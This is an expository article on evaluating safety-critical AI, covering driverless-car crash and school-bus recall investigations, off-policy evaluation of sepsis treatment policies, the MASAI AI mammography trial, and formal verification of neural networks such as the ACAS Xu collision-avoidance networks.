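On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. After stopping, it drove about six metres towards the side of the road with her underneath. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

Cruise explained in its recall filing that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side collision, which is sensible after most minor collisions but dangerous when someone is under the car. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

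A test that ends at the first impact cannot reveal this fault. Ordinary driving would seldom have revealed it either, since Cruise estimated that a similar collision might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, ruling out even a rate of one in 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without such a collision, far more than Cruise's driverless cars had covered. Engineers could have tested the situation with a dummy, but they would have had to think of it first.

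Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out that the taxi had dragged the victim. Without that fact, the crash appeared to be a human driver's mistake, with the taxi having almost no chance to avoid the victim. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. The omission matters beyond Cruise because public crash data on driverless cars rely heavily on operators' own descriptions.

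### Waymo and the school buses

An American school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On a two-lane road without a median, traffic in both directions must stop until the bus has finished loading or unloading.

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it, close to children who were getting off. A media report led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

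The news from Atlanta prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found 20 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles since the start of the school year. Its bus drivers had not reported any of them.

Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA on 10 December. Its software already had a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and drive it off to clear the path. The fault came from the combination of these two useful functions. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles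 in the recall had the fault.

This may not explain every incident. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed, whereas Waymo described cars that set off again too early. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had also recorded nine passes since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause.

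Waymo could plausibly have caught the fault before release. Its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so it could have replayed recorded stops with the new software and checked whether the car moved too soon. Replay works unusually well here because the bus is stationary and the correct action is to wait, so it matters less that recorded traffic can't react to what the car does. Waymo would have needed many replays, since the fault appeared in only some encounters.

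### A repair that did not end the problem

Waymo updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the Austin district's lawyer wrote that five more violations had occurred since Waymo's assurance of 5 November, though some may have involved cars that had not yet been updated. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined.

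In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that "another two or three violations" followed a four-hour session with two Waymo cars. A short session could easily miss such a fault. If a car wrongly drove off once in 500 encounters, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no failures in 100 staged encounters. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

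A later case had a different cause. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The Waymo's error came from a person and from a design that let one wrong answer override a correct stop, so a software update that stopped cars from making way for buses would not have prevented it.

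On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether Waymo's recall repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA stated in the filing that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the repair was complete.

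That finding shows that the cars kept passing buses after the repair, but the repair may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair, and about 35 school weeks passed between the repair and the query. If 60% of the incidents came after the repair and the count ran until November 2026, the number per school week would still have fallen by about 60%, even though the fleet grew over that time. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

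The Austin school district's counts are too small to show whether violations became less frequent. The district documented 19 violations in roughly 13 school weeks up to 20 November, and five more in about five school weeks up to mid-January. At the earlier rate, the second period would have had about seven violations on average, and five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

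Waymo replied to the query that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations would be encouraging if it reflects the cars' behaviour, but a citation requires somebody to record the car passing the bus and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

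Later in November Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The closed-lane recall came five months after Waymo updated its software for a similar fault in construction zones. The hand-signal fault resembles the school-bus fault, since in both a car stops correctly and then moves too soon.

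### One fault in every car

Suppose 1,000 human drivers each have a 1% chance of a dangerous habit, such as ignoring school buses. About ten of them will have it. If 1,000 cars run the same software, and that software has a 1% chance of the same fault, then either all the cars have it or, far more likely, none do. The average is ten faulty drivers in both cases, but one undetected mistake in shared software can cause problems on every street where the fleet drives.

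For this reason, one well-investigated incident can teach us much more about a driverless fleet than about human drivers. When a driver in Austin passes a school bus, the police learn about that driver, but investigators who trace a Waymo's pass to its software learn about thousands of cars, including those that have not yet encountered the conditions that trigger the fault. Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated its affected cars in 12 days, and no city could retrain all its drivers in that time. But if a repair misses part of the problem, that part remains in every car.

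A good average crash rate can easily hide a fault like this one. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour, so its crash rate was unaffected. If a car had hit and injured one child, Waymo's reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians would have fallen only from 92% to 91%.

When the violations continued, Waymo pointed to its low rate of pedestrian injuries. Koopman replies that a good average does not excuse a known fault, and proposes that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. Taken literally, this standard is too strict for judging whether a fleet reduces harm overall, since a car that is worse in one rare situation could still save many lives in others. It is reasonable, though, for a fault the operator knows about, especially when, as with school buses, the operator could avoid the situation at certain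 hours while working on a repair.

The absence of collisions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers make 42 million illegal passes a year, and nearly all of them end without anyone being hurt. Even careless drivers would probably make a few dozen passes without a collision.

### Publicity and missing denominators

News coverage can make rare failures look typical. Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence and shut down both programmes, although they may not be representative of driverless-car crashes. In the year Herzberg died, 36,560 people were killed on American roads, and few of those deaths made national news. The attention a case receives also doesn't show how serious the fault was. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing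 minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the driving in this widely reported collision may have been better than in many unreported cases of a car passing a stopped school bus.

The objection is correct that two notorious crashes cannot show how often driverless cars crash, and that 24 violations in Austin cannot show how often a Waymo ignores a school bus. But one confirmed case is enough to show that a fault exists, however much coverage it receives. Publicity also helped to uncover the school-bus fault, because Austin checked its recordings only after the news from Atlanta. Without cameras on the buses, the district might still have no record of the problem. Case counts can therefore overstate or understate a fault, depending on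 how closely people look for it.

Comparisons with human drivers need the same care. Koopman estimates that the number of violations in Austin equalled 12% of Waymo's roughly 200 cars there, compared with about 1% for human drivers. But NHTSA's figures of about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week imply that each Waymo drives 1,000 miles a week, roughly five times as far as the average American driver. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from twelvefold to between twofold and threefold. This adjustment doesn't account for how often each group meets a stopped bus.

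In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. With that number, the regulator could calculate a failure rate, in violations per encounter, before and after the repair. Austin's bus cameras also film human drivers, so the footage could provide a human benchmark for the same stops.

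## Clinical trials and patient records as tests of medical AI

Hospitals record nearly every admission, treatment and death, so they have the kind of count that is missing for Waymo's school-bus encounters. But each record shows only what happened under the treatment the patient received, and nobody can rerun the illness with a different drug. Developers of medical AI can instead estimate from past records how a new treatment policy would have performed, or test it on patients in a supervised trial.

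### Why patients are hard to simulate

A simulator good enough for trial and error would have to predict how patients respond to treatments that doctors rarely give. Type 1 diabetes comes closest to having such a simulator. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) report in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* that American regulators accept a blood glucose simulator in place of animal tests before human trials of automatic insulin systems. They also reviewed 50 studies that used reinforcement learning to derive treatment policies from existing data. Forty-five judged the policy only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a trial in people.

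Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is much harder to simulate. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) compared Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, with records of 11,094 sepsis patients during their first four hours in intensive care. In at least some situations, Pulse was wrong about 10 of the 14 quantities they examined. For example, it underestimated skin temperature and overestimated blood glucose.

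A direct comparison of simulated and real patients can mislead, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records may omit. Cornish and colleagues instead identified which predictions must be wrong given the records, whatever the doctors' reasons were. Suppose 40% of patients received a drug and 80% of them survived. If everyone had received it, between 32% (0.4 × 0.8) and 92% (32% + the untreated 60%) would have survived. A simulator that predicts 95% survival must therefore be wrong, while one that predicts 60% could be right or wrong. Without further assumptions, records can show that a simulator is inaccurate but not that it is accurate.

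### Judging a new policy from old decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would have performed, using decisions that doctors made under their own policies. The usual method is importance sampling, which also corrects the crash rates in accelerated traffic tests. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain how it applies to sepsis. Every few hours, doctors decide how much fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. If a patient in recorded condition sₜ received treatment aₜ at decision t, the patient's weight is

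w = ∏ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctor(aₜ | sₜ)

where each π is the probability that the policy chooses that treatment. The estimated value of the new policy is the average of wR over all patients, where R is the outcome, such as +100 for survival and −100 for death.

If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, the numerator of each fraction is 1 when the doctor gave that treatment and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement makes the product zero, and the patient drops out of the estimate. Suppose there are 4,000 patients with 13 decisions each, and doctors chose the recommended treatment 70% of the time. The chance of agreement on all 13 decisions is 0.7¹³, or just under 1%, so about 39 patients remain, and each counts as 103 patients. If doctors agreed half the time, fewer than one patient would be expected to remain.

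An estimate's effective sample size is the number of patients it actually depends on. Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found an effective sample size of 25. Those patients were also unrepresentative, with an average stay of 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice had an effective sample size of only 167. If 5 of 25 patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the true death rate would run from 7% to 41%, which is far too wide to show that a policy saves lives.

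More elaborate estimators reduce the noise by accepting some bias, but can give absurd results. One ranked never treating anyone above what the doctors did. The only patients who matched that policy had received neither fluid nor vasopressors, and they were mostly less ill. Hardly any very sick patients went untreated, so the weights could not correct for this difference in severity. Another estimate, from a statistical model fitted to the records, was so high that it implied nobody would die.

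The learned policies had a similar fault. They tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because in the records many such patients died after aggressive treatment and almost none went without it.

### What doctors knew and the records omit

Even with millions of patients, off-policy evaluation has to assume that there are no unrecorded confounders, meaning factors that affected both the doctors' choices and the outcomes among patients with the same recorded condition.

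Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside. Without a certain drug, 50% of the patients who look worse would die, and 10% of the others. The drug reduces both rates by a fifth, to 40% and 8%. Doctors give it to 80% of the patients who look worse and 20% of the others. Of the treated patients, 33.6% die, compared with 18% of the untreated ones, so a useful drug appears harmful. If doctors had assigned it by coin toss, 24% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones would have died, which shows the true benefit.

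Collecting more records of the same kind would not remove this error. Gottesman and colleagues explain that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every confounder, so researchers must rely on clinicians' knowledge of how they make decisions. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, add that earlier decisions shape the outcomes in the records. For example, if doctors correctly judge that a patient is dying and stop aggressive treatment, a program could wrongly learn that stopping caused the death.

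### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the training data covered 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigned each block to one of 750 states, and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses to maximise survival. On average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors had given. In off-policy evaluation, its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy.

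Three of the AI Clinician's developers had also worked on the critique by Gottesman and colleagues, which appeared six months earlier and used the same 25 treatments, the same main database and, for its statistical tests, 750 states. The critique also undermines a second kind of evidence the developers presented, a plot of death rates against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the program recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found that death rates under their own learned policy's plot were lowest where the gap was zero. But they got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

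Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 runs, giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors. They argued that the scoring gives almost no weight to difficult cases in which the program chose differently from the doctors, so disagreeing can keep deaths from lowering its score. They also objected to averaging data over four-hour blocks. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and recovers after a vasopressor within one block, the average may look normal, and the program could learn to give vasopressors to people with normal blood pressure. Their own version of the program recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

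Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this version used a different model and only 5,366 patients, so its behaviour reveals little about theirs. That is a fair objection to the single-patient example. They also explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method kept only the healthiest patients, and that their program could not have benefited in this way because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This makes one bias less likely, but by explaining the score this way they also concede that the scoring method can rank a dangerous policy above standard care.

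The developers had sensibly limited the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. They also reported that their model of patients predicted a death rate of 22.47% under the doctors' policy, compared with an actual rate of 22.5%. This shows only that the model reproduced the care it was built from, not that it could predict the effect of different care. The developers described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective trials.

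### Sepsis research since then

Later work found that the way records are prepared can create an apparent benefit. Frost and colleagues examined real insulin decisions in intensive care. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell within the same time block, standard processing reversed their order in more than 70% of cases, so the reading looked like a result of the treatment it had prompted.

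They then trained policies on data from 30 virtual patients in the diabetes simulator, where they could compare estimates of each policy's results with its actual results. Policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Yet off-policy evaluation on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour blocks predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. The estimates were reasonably accurate when the data kept its original timings. Off-policy evaluation is harder with real records, because they can contain confounders that the simulated data lacked.

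Shengpu Tang of Emory University and colleagues found a related fault in most sepsis studies of this kind from the past decade, including their own, according to Developments Today's *Researchers identify a hidden error in sepsis AI research*. A small misalignment in the data let future information influence earlier decisions. When they corrected the timing in simulations based on real records, the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared, and the learned policies neither raised nor lowered mortality. Shorter time blocks may also help, since Sun and Tang (2026) got the best overall results with blocks of one or two hours in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

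*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of a narrower question, when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients with septic shock who are already receiving a vasopressor. The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and checked it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death were 19% lower, with an interval of 9% to 27%.

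The researchers calculated how strong a confounder would have to be to explain this result. Because deaths were common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted, and the threshold is

1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

An unrecorded factor could therefore account for the whole benefit if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and the risk of death by a ratio of 1.46. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient is could easily be linked to both that strongly. The benefit was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted the program's goals equally. *ABC’S of AI* (2026) notes that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs have found a much smaller reduction in deaths, about 5%, with an interval that includes no effect.

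A randomised trial can test the timing of vasopressin directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes VASSPR, a trial that assigns hospitals to start the drug when the dose of other vasopressors reaches either a low or a high threshold. It tests two simple rules, not the learned one, but it could show whether starting earlier helps. Patient records are useful for choosing which policies to test in such trials, especially policies close to current practice, for which the effective sample size is larger.

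Doctors can also catch some of a program's mistakes. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, estimated from 6,928 patients' records that an AI system improved on doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 intensive-care physicians six complex cases, with advice in one of three forms. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Had they always followed the advice, they would have done so 31.8% of the time. The doctors filtered out much of the bad advice, but this comparison does not show that they did better than they would have without advice.

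### Epic's sepsis alarm

A program that only predicts illness is easier to check against records than one that chooses treatments, because its predictions can be compared with what happened. Even so, hundreds of hospitals were using a sepsis alarm from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, before an outside study found that it performed poorly.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. The alarm scored 0.63, while Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction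 model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The alarm caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). Of 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The alarm would catch 23 of them, miss 47, and go off in about 170 stays without sepsis.

Part of this gap came from how performance was measured rather than from moving to a new hospital. Epic disputed the study, and University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers explaining that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The Michigan team also excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. This makes the tool look worse, but it is the right test because an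 alert is of little use once doctors have started treatment.

A later study of several health systems gives clearer evidence of distribution shift. The alarm, which more than half of American hospitals used by then, did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide for a hospital that treats unusually sick patients, and such a hospital needs to check the alarm on its own records first.

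Another alarm, TREWS, has more encouraging results. In a study of more than 590,000 hospital encounters, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a patient's alert within three hours than when they did not. But the researchers did not assign those responses at random, and clinicians may respond faster on better-staffed wards or in clearer cases. Critics argued that such differences had severely biased the result, and the developers replied that adjusting for them did not change their conclusions. Switching the alarm on in randomly chosen wards would avoid much of this dispute.

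### The MASAI breast-screening trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden's MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography screening randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

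In the other group, a commercial AI program rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this approach found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

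The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. This outcome was chosen because screening can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | about 338 | about 262 |
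| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's aim was to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio is

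0.88 × e^(±1.96 √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

which matches the published one. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its aim.

The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in headlines could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the confidence interval includes an 18% increase. A trial would need to be about 11 times as large to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. The evidence that AI increased sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). However, screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The next screening might have caught many of the extra cancers anyway, and some might never have caused harm. Finding either kind still raises sensitivity, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

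### Why a trial could answer this question

Randomisation removes the problem of confounders because chance decides who gets AI support. But a trial, like a road test, also needs enough events for a precise estimate. If interval cancers were 100 times rarer, a trial would need more than 10 million women to reach the same precision.

Sepsis treatment is well suited to a trial by this standard. If 30% of patients die under standard care and a new policy lowers this to 27%, a trial of about 7,100 patients would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But a trial can easily miss a rare software fault. If a fault seriously harmed one woman in a million, there would have been only about a 5% chance of even one case among the 53,000 women in MASAI's AI group. If no such harm occurred in a group of that size, the rule of three would show only that the rate is below about one in 18,000.

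Doctors also remained in charge throughout the trial, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. If the AI wrongly rated a mammogram as low-risk, it still got one reading instead of two. This made the trial acceptable to run, but the result applies to radiologists working with AI and does not show that the program could safely read mammograms alone. The crash rate of a supervised Tesla similarly measures the car and driver together.

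Supervision is harder when an AI system recommends treatments. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* points out that a program meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend a treatment that doctors would not have chosen. A supervising doctor must then distinguish an unfamiliar improvement from a mistake, and may reject both.

The MASAI result is also limited to the program and reading procedure that the trial used. The final results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined, and a supplier can release several new versions in that time. A later version needs separate evidence, as updated driving software does. A hospital could detect a large drop in accuracy by running the old and new versions on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. But this test would not show how radiologists would respond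 to the new version's advice.

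## Proofs, run-time guards and safety cases

Trials, crash records and simulations all sample a system's behaviour, so they can miss failures that fall outside the sample. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range. Engineers can now prove useful facts about neural networks, but mostly about small networks or small changes to a single input.

### Proving a property for every input

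Engineers set up a proof by choosing a range of inputs and a property that the network's output should have throughout that range. A program called a verifier then searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*). If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

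A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each hidden unit is a ReLU, which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Testing a thousand values of x would leave infinitely many untested.

A quick method is to compute bounds for the whole input range at once. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x. Each hidden unit therefore lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound on y is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two hidden units as independent, even though they can never both equal 1.

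Splitting the range of x at zero gives an exact answer. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A network with n such units could need up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Practical verifiers need far fewer cases on most networks, because the quick bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off and so doesn't need to be split.

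### The collision-avoidance networks

Reluplex was the first well-known verifier to handle networks designed for a real safety task. The networks were designed for ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. ACAS Xu originally looked up each decision in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the intruder and the two aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible instructions: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

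Earlier checks had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations that fell between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
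| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

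The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to correct it by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged that behaviour acceptable, so a failed proof can also mean that the property was too strict. The proofs also had a small gap, because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and its safeguards did not guarantee that rounding errors would be avoided.

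### Safe advice and unsafe flights

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and how the aircraft moves in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the motion of two aircraft.

The analysis generously assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every instruction at once, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. It defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude.

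Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this second by second, building chains of earlier positions. If any chain reaches back to a point where the aircraft are still out of the system's range, about 11.5 miles apart, a normal start can lead to a collision; otherwise it can't. They rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid before giving them to the networks, to keep the number of cases finite.

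They found unsafe encounters in under a minute, and the same encounters ended in collisions when they removed the rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice changed from left to right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as inputs to a network.

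Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 680 to 820 mph, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The system is meant to work from about 70 to 820 mph, so the proof covers less than a fifth of its speed range. They found a collision in the original system at 657 mph, just below the speeds the proof covers.

Random simulation found far fewer of these failures. In level flight, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none. These figures illustrate the difference between average and worst-case reliability found in Go. A collision-avoidance system could reduce total collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. The figures don't estimate the risk in real airspace, because the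 encounters were spread evenly over all speeds and angles and the networks were an early prototype.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on several sets of problems.

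| Network | Parameters | Range of inputs | Proved | Counterexamples | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Wide ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state of the simulated system | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to one photo, from a single pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |
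| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to every pixel of one small photo | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Road-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes to every pixel of one photo of a sign | 0 | 36 | 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A verifier can handle a network with 138 million parameters if the question concerns small changes to one photo, but it fails on more than a third of questions about transformers a two-thousandth of that size. No tool proved any property for the road signs.

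Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One such network classified 83.5% of small photos correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and a verifier could prove that 35.5% would still be classified correctly after any change within that larger limit.

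A bug in the program that produces a proof can also make the proof wrong. Eight tools lost points for wrong or unsupported answers, five of them at least ten times and the winner once. One lower-ranked tool reported proving all 200 transformer properties, which may be a breakthrough or a bug. The set could not expose false proofs, because the designers had filtered out questions with known counterexamples. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check. Verifiers have become easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it gave no wrong answers.

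Memory also limits the size of networks that can be verified. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the calculation between two processors, which halved the peak memory needed on each but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks.

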